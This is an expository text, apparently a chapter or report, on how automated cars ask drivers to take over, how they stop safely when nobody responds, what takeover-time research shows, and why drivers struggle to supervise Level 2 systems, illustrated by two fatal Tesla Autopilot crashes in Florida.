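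When there is no obstacle, the car can use the ten seconds to slow down. If it brakes gently from 130 km/h, at 1 metre per second squared, it covers 311 metres instead of 361 and ends up at 94 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes 85 metres instead of 163. This cuts the total stopping distance by 128 metres, and a driver who answers takes over a slower car. But drivers behind have no obvious reason to expect a car to slow down on an open road, and the rules don't require hazard lights until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins.

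### Designing the request

Designers combine signals because a driver reading a report can miss a dashboard light, and one wearing headphones can miss a chime. Both will feel the seat vibrate, but a vibration alone doesn't tell them what to do. Under the United Nations rules, a request to take over needs a visual signal from the start, with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds, it must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. A film playing on the car's own screen must stop as soon as the request begins, but the car has no such control over a phone or printed papers.

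For a planned exit, the designer can add an earlier stage. The car might announce two minutes ahead that the motorway section is ending, then issue the request a minute later, which would let the driver finish her paragraph. However, she may get used to messages that require no action. In an unplanned event, the car may not have time for a preliminary notice.

The designer also has to choose how strong the first request should be. Starting with the loudest sound and the vibration together could save up to four seconds, but it could startle a driver holding a cup of coffee. If every request is equally alarming, the driver can't tell a motorway exit from a failed sensor. It seems sensible to begin gently for a planned exit and at full strength for a fault. The next section covers experiments on how quickly and how well people respond to such signals.

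The system then has to determine whether the driver has taken over. During a request, the regulation lets it release control once she has taken hold of the wheel and it has confirmed that she is attentive. It may count her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or has her head turned towards the driving task. This prevents the car from handing over to someone who is holding the wheel but looking at her phone.

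A camera can also misclassify an attentive driver as inattentive, for instance because of her sunglasses. She and the car are then both steering, so she needs a way to override the system. She can do this by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. If she brakes with her hands off the wheel, the car slows and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering because otherwise braking could leave nobody steering.

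After the release, the driver has the whole driving task. The rules forbid the car to switch automatically to a lesser mode that still steers or controls speed continuously, such as Level 2, even though this softer change might feel more comfortable. A driver who feels the wheel moving by itself could easily believe that the car is still responsible, which is a case of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which system is active. The car may give her corrective steering help that fades away, and emergency braking stays on.

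### When nobody answers

Here is the sequence at 130 km/h for a driver who never responds, if the car starts its manoeuvre as early as the rules allow and stops in its lane:

| Time | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The request begins |
| 4 s | 144 m | The request must by now be stronger, with a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s | 361 m | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on |
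| 19 s | 524 m | The car comes to rest after braking at 4 metres per second squared |

The car should normally brake no harder than that, but it may brake sharply for a moment as a last attempt to rouse the driver.

The car also has to choose where to stop. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the hard shoulder. It gives test procedures only for the first two, which are the simplest, and doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop. The United Nations requires any system that works above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that the car can reach the shoulder if there is one.

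Changing lanes becomes harder as the car slows down. Suppose it is in the middle lane of a motorway with a 130 km/h limit and wants to move to the slower lane on its way to the shoulder. Even if its sensors detect nothing behind, the rules make it assume that a vehicle is approaching at 160 km/h from just beyond their range. The other driver should not have to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared, or come closer than the distance the automated car covers in half a second. If the car has signalled for three seconds and already begun to drift across, the clear distance it needs behind it is

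(*u* − *v*)²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5*v*,

where *u* is the speed of the approaching vehicle and *v* is the car's own speed, both in metres per second. At 80 km/h, the car needs 78 metres. At 40 km/h, it needs 156. A system that brakes first and looks for the shoulder afterwards may find that it is now too slow to get there.

The regulation normally forbids the lane change during the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, with exceptions such as when the hard shoulder is about to end. While changing lanes, the car uses its indicators instead of the hazard lights. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop with its wheels on the line.

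A driver who wakes up while the car is bringing itself to a stop can make the situation more dangerous. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, reports four studies, beginning with a video survey in which people judged different manoeuvres. Participants often preferred a different response from the car's, and Karakaya concludes that this mismatch is the main reason drivers step in. A driver who sees her car stopping in a live lane may well grab the wheel and pull out without checking for traffic alongside.

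SAE International's J3016 allows a Level 4 system to refuse a takeover if this reduces the risk of a crash, but a Level 3 car can't reasonably refuse control to a driver it has just spent ten seconds calling. The United Nations rules let her take over during the manoeuvre, though the car may weaken or suppress her input if it detects that she is about to cause a collision. Karakaya found that helping drivers to decide, based on the traffic in neighbouring lanes, could reduce the risk under some circumstances. This is probably better than blocking them, since it also helps a driver who has a good reason to intervene.

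A driver who has not responded to a light, a sound, a vibration and a jab of the brakes may be ill. The regulation's paragraphs on the manoeuvre require hazard lights but not an emergency call. Manufacturers should add a call that reports the car's position and lane, because the driver may be unable to make one.

### Where a stopped car is safe

A stopped car in a car park usually only delays the driver behind. On a motorway, suppose a car has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 130 km/h, first sees it from 100 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, she hits it at about 99 km/h. A busy lane might carry 1,500 vehicles an hour, so if the car stands there for ten minutes, 250 drivers have to notice it in time. The first few have no queue of braking cars ahead to warn them.

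The best place to stop also depends on what has gone wrong. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is. The shuttle can't detect what is ahead, and it is moving slowly enough for an immediate stop to do little harm.

Whether a stop in a live motorway lane counts as a minimal risk condition may depend on what else the car could have done. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers a car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. The car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane with its flashers on and calling for help could be the best response possible for any working system. The centre distinguishes this ideal response from the best response that a particular system is capable of. By that reasoning,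 a healthy car that stops in a live lane because it was not designed to change lanes has achieved the best response it is capable of, but a better system would have reached the shoulder.

Under the United Nations rules, the car should stop where the risk is as low as circumstances allow. However, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that the regulation never defines risk. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This definition gives an engineer little help in deciding whether a car in the left-hand lane of a German Autobahn should stop where it is or cross two lanes of traffic with a weakened sensor. Two manufacturers could make opposite choices and both claim to have minimised the risk.

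### Moving off again

Under the United Nations rules, the automated system switches off after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car may not move without manual input. The driver can then drive away, but she can't use the automated system again until she has switched the car off and restarted it. (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists an adopted amendment that revises the wording about the system's status after a restart.) The restart requirement at least prevents a sleepy driver from turning the system back on and nodding off again straight away.

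Driving away after the stop can be the most dangerous part. Suppose the driver wakes in a stationary car in a lane where traffic is moving at 130 km/h. If she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, she takes 18 seconds to match that speed and covers 326 metres, while a car behind her covers 652. She needs a gap of at least 326 metres, or nine seconds, but the average gap in the busy lane is 2.4 seconds. From the hard shoulder, she may be able to build up speed before joining the traffic.

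A Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, studied what a remote operator should do when a private car of this kind has stopped. They found that regulations cover in detail how a car should come to a stop but include very little on how it should set off again. EU rules let it set off only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. In Germany, a remote operator has to approve the manoeuvre the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the system can't move off by itself, a driver has to go to the car and move it.

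Whether the car can drive on after a stop depends on what caused it. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes, including flash ice, lost radio contact, power failure and interference by passengers. A car stopped by rain may be back inside its domain after ten minutes, but waiting won't help a car that has reached the end of its mapped area. After a fault, the operator has to work out whether the car can rejoin the traffic, can only drive to the next exit, or should stay where it is. The information comes mostly from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. Tesla's remote parking users had the same problem when snow covered the cameras that they and the software both relied on.

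Moving a damaged car even a short distance can make things worse. The connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers steering round a stationary car will not expect it to start moving. A car that has stopped safely on the hard shoulder because of rain may be safer staying there after the rain ends than rejoining fast traffic from a standstill.

Kröger and Brettin worked through such cases by drawing branching diagrams for five of the causes, in two brainstorming sessions with no more than eight participants. The method works well for finding decisions that nobody has planned for, but it doesn't show how often they will arise. In most of the cases the car could reach its stop safely, but in some the operator might have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at unacceptable risk.

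Their most useful suggestion is to prevent that choice by changing the domain. If the only stop available on a stretch of road is too dangerous, the car should not drive itself there, even if it can handle the driving. A motorway system might then have to call its driver back before a long bridge with no hard shoulder, even on a clear day with every sensor working.

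## How well drivers take over

Under the United Nations rules, a driver normally gets ten seconds to take over. That is plenty of time to put down a report and take hold of the steering wheel, but working out what the surrounding traffic is doing can take longer.

### From the chime to understanding the road

When the chime sounds at 8.38, the commuter glances up, puts her hands on the wheel, and then brakes or steers. Some seconds later she is holding her lane and keeping a steady distance from the lorry ahead. She may work out where the other vehicles are and what they are likely to do before she touches the wheel, or well after she has started driving.

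Researchers have measured "takeover time" to different points in this sequence, so their figures are hard to compare. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and chose the driver's first conscious input as the end point. Experimenters usually take this to be the moment when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent. The reviewers rejected hands on the wheel, partly because people reach for the controls about equally fast in very different situations, so timing only that step might hide the added difficulty of a crowded road.

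*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which eight professional driving assessors went through traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself. When the screen turned red, one participant went straight for the two buttons that returned control, and said afterwards that it had happened by itself, perhaps before they were ready.

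Attention recovers more slowly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. If the commuter takes control after three seconds at 130 km/h, she travels another 433 metres before the 15 seconds have passed.

A fast response can be a bad one. Suppose a driver sees brake lights, swerves within a second and hits a car that was overtaking her. Another driver who spends two more seconds checking the mirror and then brakes gently has a longer takeover time but avoids the crash.

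Researchers try to capture the difference by measuring what happens after the driver's first input. A common measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. This measure can mislead because drivers often keep a long time to collision by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for them and can endanger whoever is behind. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of how well a takeover went, with no agreed standard among them.

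In ordinary traffic, the danger often increases after the driver takes over. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of the events they analysed, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

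Some of this is unavoidable, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and often had no request to take over, so the data don't show how fast a driver who was reading would react. But they are a reason why a test should continue for several seconds after the driver's first input.

### Typical times, and what they depend on

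The most widely cited average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, from a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Liang and colleagues use this figure in their review. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied more. Takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Wang and Zhou, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening.

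Takeover times vary partly because drivers respond faster when they have less time. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over. Those with five seconds took 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven took 2.89. A manufacturer therefore can't treat quick responses under a short time limit as proof that the limit is long enough, because the drivers may have rushed.

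From ten studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average of 6.00 seconds left over for steering, braking and looking around. They call the remainder the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Together the two averages suggest a budget of almost nine seconds, but the evidence for that figure is weaker than it seems. One study, which recommended 15 seconds, raises the average buffer, which is about 5.3 seconds without it. Eight of the 11 studies the review compares recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so they might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets.

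### Traffic, reading, sleepiness, age and practice

Drivers take over more slowly in busy traffic. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, according to Liang and colleagues. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that varied both traffic and mental load. It used 57 participants and a simulator that drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. Everyone did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre.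 While the car drove, participants watched a moving blue box and pressed a button if its position matched an earlier one. The task became harder the further back they had to remember.

Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task also brought them closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it had no clear effect on how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

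*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 38 drivers at Villanova University, found that the hazard mattered more than the mental task. A recorded voice asked drivers to take control at a fixed point on the road, and they then met either a pedestrian in the roadway or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. From their first input, they needed about 15 seconds to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 to clear the vehicle. These times cover the whole manoeuvre after the driver has responded, so they are not comparable with the 2.72-second average.

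Holding a conversation or doing a spoken memory task did not noticeably change either figure. But participants rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, the reverse of what the researchers predicted, so the experiment may be a poor test of mental load. The pedestrian also walked into the road before stopping, so some of the extra time may be due to the scene rather than the driver's condition.

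A driver who is reading a report has to put it down and look up, and neither of these tasks reproduces that well. Zhang and colleagues found that people holding a device took longer to respond than people with free hands. This suggests that designers should worry more about what occupies drivers' eyes and hands than about how hard drivers are thinking.

Studies disagree on whether older drivers take over more slowly. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, younger people who were reading took 3.61 seconds to take over, and older people took 4.33. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups, and the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers may still want more notice. Liang and colleagues describe a study in which older drivers preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

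Tired drivers take over less well than alert ones. In a study by Feldhütter and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, fatigued drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose poorer paths and were more likely to crash. The automation may cause some of this tiredness, since a driver with nothing to do for half an hour can become drowsy even after a good night's sleep. This is most likely when the system works well on long, monotonous stretches.

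Drivers respond faster with practice. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two on-road studies in which response times fell over several rides. Some of the improvement probably comes from familiarity with the signal, because a driver on her fifth ride no longer has to work out what the chime means. Her faster response doesn't necessarily mean she has become better at steering around an obstacle.

Changing the takeover signal has a smaller effect. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone, 2.15 seconds when it was combined with vibration, and 2.22 seconds when it was combined with both vibration and sound.

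### When no request comes

A test on a German racetrack was less reassuring. The vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology had 49 people each ride in a real car for 40 minutes, according to DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024). The participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a hidden joystick. During the ride, participants did an activity they chose, such as answering emails or reading a book.

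After a clear request to take over, participants put their hands on the wheel in 5.1 seconds on average. That is nearly twice the pooled average time to the first steering or braking input, which normally comes after the hands are on the wheel. The participants had never used this kind of car and were absorbed in tasks they had chosen, which may explain the difference. Four participants did not try to take over.

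Later the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane without any warning. Nobody took control in time. Six people recovered when the car was already partly across the line, and 40 reacted too late or never reacted.

A fallback user is supposed to notice obvious faults even without a takeover request, but she can't feel a gentle drift. A manufacturer therefore can't count on her to correct mistakes that the car doesn't detect.

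The unexplained requests also made people watch more. After a false alarm, they spent about 44 per cent of their time watching the traffic and the controls, up from 35 per cent before. After the drift, they spent 54 per cent. This probably made them safer, but a driver who watches more than half the time loses much of the benefit of a Level 3 system.

Warnings also made a large difference in an experiment with 72 people in a Level 3 simulator. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* puts the probability of a collision at 6 per cent when drivers received a timely warning and as high as 52 per cent when they didn't. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit. The figures are preliminary because the project, led by Camila Correa-Julian at the University of California, Los Angeles, has so far produced only a review draft.

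The scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so 6 per cent is not an estimate of what would happen on a motorway. Everyone in the Delft experiment avoided a crash, but some of the warned drivers here did not, which shows how much the results depend on the chosen scenario.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a manufacturer measures an average takeover time of just under three seconds and allows drivers ten. Ten seconds may still be too short for the slowest drivers, and the average gives very little information about them.

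Takeover times have a long tail to the right, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take 15 or 20. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It means that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. As an illustration, let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms be 0.5. The share of takeovers that last longer than *t* seconds is then

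1 − Φ(ln(*t*/2.5)/0.5),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For ten seconds, ln(10/2.5) is 1.386, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.77. About 0.28 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.77 standard deviations above the middle. For seven seconds the share is about 2 per cent.

The next table gives the number of late responses in a million takeovers, both for this spread and for a wider one with the same median.

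| Time budget | Late responses, log standard deviation 0.5 | Late responses, log standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 20,000 | 71,000 |
| 10 s | 2,800 | 24,000 |
| 15 s | 170 | 5,200 |

The mean is 2.8 seconds in the first case and 3.2 seconds in the second. Despite this small difference, the second group misses a ten-second limit more than eight times as often.

The smaller spread is realistic for drivers in one controlled situation. The means and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for individual experimental conditions imply spreads between about 0.26 and 0.56. On real roads, alert and sleepy drivers use the same system in both light and heavy traffic, so the overall spread will probably be wider.

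Making every driver slightly faster does little to reduce very late responses. If a better chime took 0.3 seconds off every response in the first case, the mean would fall by more than a tenth, but responses taking more than ten seconds would fall only from 2,800 to about 2,300 per million. A designer who wants fewer late responses should find out which drivers were late and why, perhaps because they were asleep or had a laptop wedged against the wheel.

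The commuter, who gets two requests a day on 220 working days, would be late about once a year if she matched the average driver. But a few people may account for most of the late responses. If one driver in a hundred accounted for all of them, that driver would be late for more than a quarter of requests. A test with a single request per person can't distinguish the two patterns.

A driver who responds late won't necessarily crash, because the car should be braking by then. Some drivers never respond, like the four at the racetrack. They have no takeover time, so an average can't include them, and the lognormal curve doesn't describe them because it covers only drivers who eventually respond.

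### What the experiments leave out

The Delft participants completed 513 takeovers without an accident. By the rule used earlier for failure-free miles, the crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 5,800 per million takeovers, at 95 per cent confidence. The true limit may be higher, because the rule assumes that the takeovers were independent and each person did nine. Experiments of this size work well for comparing light traffic with heavy traffic, but they are too small to detect failures that happen once in 100,000 takeovers.

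Each takeover request at Delft came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, whereas the commuter reads for 24 minutes. Participants also knew that they were there to take over, that another request would come soon and that nobody could get hurt. These conditions probably made them more alert than an owner in everyday driving, but the unfamiliar simulator may have made them slower or clumsier. Research cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found faster responses on the road than in simulators, while DEKRA's participants were slow in a real car, so there is no simple way to convert results from one setting to the other.

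Drivers tested on real roads may still expect to be asked to take over. The Dutch assessors sat behind a partition in the back of the car, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden professional drove. Over an average of 73 minutes each, they received 84 requests in total, or roughly one every seven minutes of driving. They also took control 43 times without being asked, for instance because they thought the large gap the car had left was irritating other drivers.

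The study's participants rarely behaved as if they were free to look away. They kept checking the mirrors, and when they were asked to take over, they wanted to know why. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" didn't work for them. Several recognised that this was a habit of their profession, and one thought that ordinary drivers would check the mirrors less often. The researchers used a language model to draw themes from the transcripts and checked the quotations against the recordings. They did not report takeover times. The study helps describe a good takeover, but it provides little evidence of how often the public would manage one.

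### Bainbridge's argument

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who has let a car drive her to work for five years. The best-known argument about the effects of long-term use is in psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mainly about people who supervise industrial plants.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes how designers automate whatever they can, partly because they regard people as unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring and takes control only when something has gone wrong.

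Taking control requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire and retain by using it, and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. After a long period without intervening, the operator is short of all three, yet the situation is likely to be unusual and so require more skill than routine operation. Better automation gives the operator less practice because it needs intervention less often. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

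The argument applies fairly well to the commuter. She takes over near her exit at 8.38 every working day, so she gets plenty of practice at that routine handover. She gets almost no practice at taking over in sudden heavy rain beside unmarked roadworks, and improvements to the system will make such requests even rarer. If the system also drives all her motorway miles, she no longer practises changing lanes and keeping her distance, which she will have to do when it stops driving.

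Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they rarely use applies less when the car's task is limited. The driver still has to drive through town and merge, which keeps her in practice at steering, braking and observation. The argument would apply much more to a system that did 95 per cent of her driving and needed her only when something went wrong.

Better automation leads to more failed takeovers overall only if the driver's failure rate rises by a larger factor than the number of requests falls. Suppose a car makes 100 difficult requests over some period and its driver fails at 1 per cent of them, which is one expected failure. A better car makes only ten such requests, and its less practised driver fails at 2 per cent. She is twice as likely to fail each time, but the expected number of failures drops to 0.2. Bainbridge's argument gives a strong reason to expect each response to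 get worse. It doesn't establish that the total risk increases, but nobody can assume that it decreases without measuring how quickly drivers lose their skill.

That measurement is largely missing for Level 3 cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues leave open whether long use would erode driving skill, and recommend studying owners of commercially available cars over longer periods. Such studies will be difficult for some time because so few of these cars are on sale.

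### What a designer can do about it

**Allow more time.** In the first case in the table, extending the budget from 10 to 15 seconds removes about 94 per cent of late responses. Drivers would welcome it too. In the Delft experiment, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked, and Liang and colleagues fitted a line to the answers:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

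Someone who took 2.5 seconds to respond would want about 8.3 seconds in total, and someone who took five would want 10.4.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This rule matched participants' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with a 13 per cent smaller average error. However, the total drops abruptly just above the three-second threshold. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one who is very slightly slower gets only 8.3. A manufacturer should smooth out this drop, because it gives less time to the driver who needs more.

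The experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears that a buffer of five or six seconds is best. Everyone had the same seven seconds, so the drivers with a long buffer were those who had responded within one or two. They may have done better because they were more skilled or more alert, so giving a slower driver the same buffer might not make her drive as well as they did. The study didn't test this, because it didn't adjust the time budget for any driver.

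The car can give drivers extra time only when it can predict that they will have to take over. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and go back to what they were doing.

A cabin camera can detect closed eyes better than it can detect whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

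One proposed program uses what the driver does in the first few seconds after taking control to predict whether the takeover will be hazardous. It models a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are approaching fast, and acts after a delay, and it adjusts the size of each effect as the real driver steers and brakes. In a study with 41 people, it identified hazardous takeovers earlier than a version that didn't adjust. A car could use such a prediction to brake or correct the steering, but if the prediction were false, the car would interfere with a driver who was driving safely.

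Drivers should get practice. The assessors' study compares this with pilot training, in which trainees must master manual flight before they learn to manage advanced autopilots. It suggests that licensing candidates should show they can check around the car, look for the reason for a takeover request and confirm which mode the car is in. A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, so it can include a takeover but can't show how someone behaves after months of uneventful journeys.

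Driving the motorway themselves once a week would maintain owners' ordinary skills, though it would leave them less time to read in the car. Rare emergencies are harder to practise. Surprise drills on the road would create new risks, and the false alarms at the racetrack made people less willing to look away. A simulator session every year or two seems more sensible, but few private motorists would volunteer for one.

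**The car has to be safe even if the driver never responds.** More time and better training help drivers who respond slowly or badly, but not one who has fainted. Suppose one driver in 200 never responds and the rest follow the first case in the table. With a ten-second budget, about 7,800 requests in a million would go unanswered in time. A 15-second budget would lower this to about 5,200, and even an unlimited one would leave 5,000.

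For those 5,000, the outcome depends on how safely the car can stop by itself.

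## Systems the driver must watch, and use outside the intended roads

If the commuter's motorway system were Level 2, she might never hear a chime. She would have to notice whatever the car missed and correct it in time.

Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people are bad at supervising a partially automated car, and that urging them to pay attention won't change that. Taking over may therefore be no easier for a driver who should already be looking at the road than for one who is reading a report.

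### Noticing that nothing has happened

A driver can feel a car swerve. It is harder to notice an error when the car simply carries on as before.

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary queue. If it normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking about 217 metres away. If it fails to detect the queue, it passes that point without slowing, which is the driver's first sign that something is wrong. Even firm braking takes 109 metres, so she has 108 metres, or three seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't going to brake, and press the brake pedal.

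A driver controlling the speed herself would have lifted her foot off the accelerator when she first saw the brake lights. The Level 2 driver could brake that early every time, but then she would be doing much of what the system is meant to do.

Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver acted before the Level 2 system disengaged. In 43 per cent of the 749 safety-critical takeovers they reviewed, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about three in ten of those closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, or appeared in them late or incorrectly.

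The recordings don't show which component was at fault. They also can't show how often a driver should have taken over but didn't, because the collection contains only takeovers.

### Why a good system is hard to watch

According to Koopman, researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to keep their attention on a dull task. He gives the example of a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, she will probably not be ready when it drives through the thousandth.

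Drivers learn which errors to expect from the errors they have experienced. If a car often hesitates where a slip road splits off, its driver will watch it closely there. But if it has always detected stationary traffic, she may stop checking that it does, and a warning in the manual will do little to change this after months without a failure.

Drivers' attention can fade within weeks. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 20 drivers cars with assistance systems for a month. Those whose car also steered were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample is small, but the drivers used the cars for their own journeys, which is rare in takeover experiments.

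The slow drift at the German racetrack, which nobody corrected in time, is less direct evidence because the drivers believed they were free to read.

Even an attentive driver would be unable to correct some errors. Koopman gives sudden swerves and unexpected hard braking as examples, and says manufacturers should treat these as design defects instead of relying on the driver to correct them. By the same reasoning, a Level 2 system needs to fail slowly enough for an ordinary person to respond.

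### Limits that only the manual contains

Two fatal crashes in Florida show what can happen when a Level 2 car doesn't check that it is on a suitable road.

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when a lorry crossed its path and the car struck the trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the driver had set the speed to 74 mph and that neither he nor the car braked. According to EHS Today (2017), he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

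The highway had separate carriageways but also occasional junctions. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, yet its software let them do so at up to 90 mph, as Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reports. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised a design that let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system against the manufacturer's guidance. It recommended that carmakers block such systems on roads where their use is inappropriate.

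About 18 months later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, killing the car's driver. The car was travelling at 69 mph, and again neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020).

This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. It also faulted NHTSA for having no way to verify that manufacturers had built in adequate safeguards.

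The crashes were alike in most respects, but the drivers had been using Autopilot for very different lengths of time. At Delray Beach, the driver switched it on only about ten seconds before the impact, and investigators found no hands on the wheel for up to eight of those seconds, according to Quartz's *Investigators found Autopilot was engaged in a Tesla crash in Florida*. At 69 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds. Boredom after a long drive can't explain this crash, and a reminder to hold the wheel would have come too late if it took 15 seconds to appear. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, the driver would at least have known that he had to steer and brake.

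Drivers ignore written limits for several reasons. Koopman suggests that some don't understand them, while others assume that such a capable car would enforce any limit that mattered. Someone who has used the system on the wrong road 50 times without trouble may also conclude that the manufacturer is being overcautious. Some limits are impossible for drivers to apply. For example, a driver can't know how faded a lane marking has to be before the camera stops detecting it.

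A manufacturer can enforce a limit in one of a car's modes and leave it out of another. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reproduces the conditions in the manual of a BMW 740d. The hands-free mode works only on motorway-like roads with a barrier between the carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, and only if the navigation system recognises the road.

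The conditions for using the ordinary steering assistance cover speed, lane width and the driver's hands, but not the type of road. Going by these conditions, an owner could use it on a road like the one at Williston. The distance control it relies on does not slow down for crossing traffic, although the car has separate collision warnings.

### Crashes on the roads the system was made for

Blocking the wrong roads would not have prevented two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped highways.

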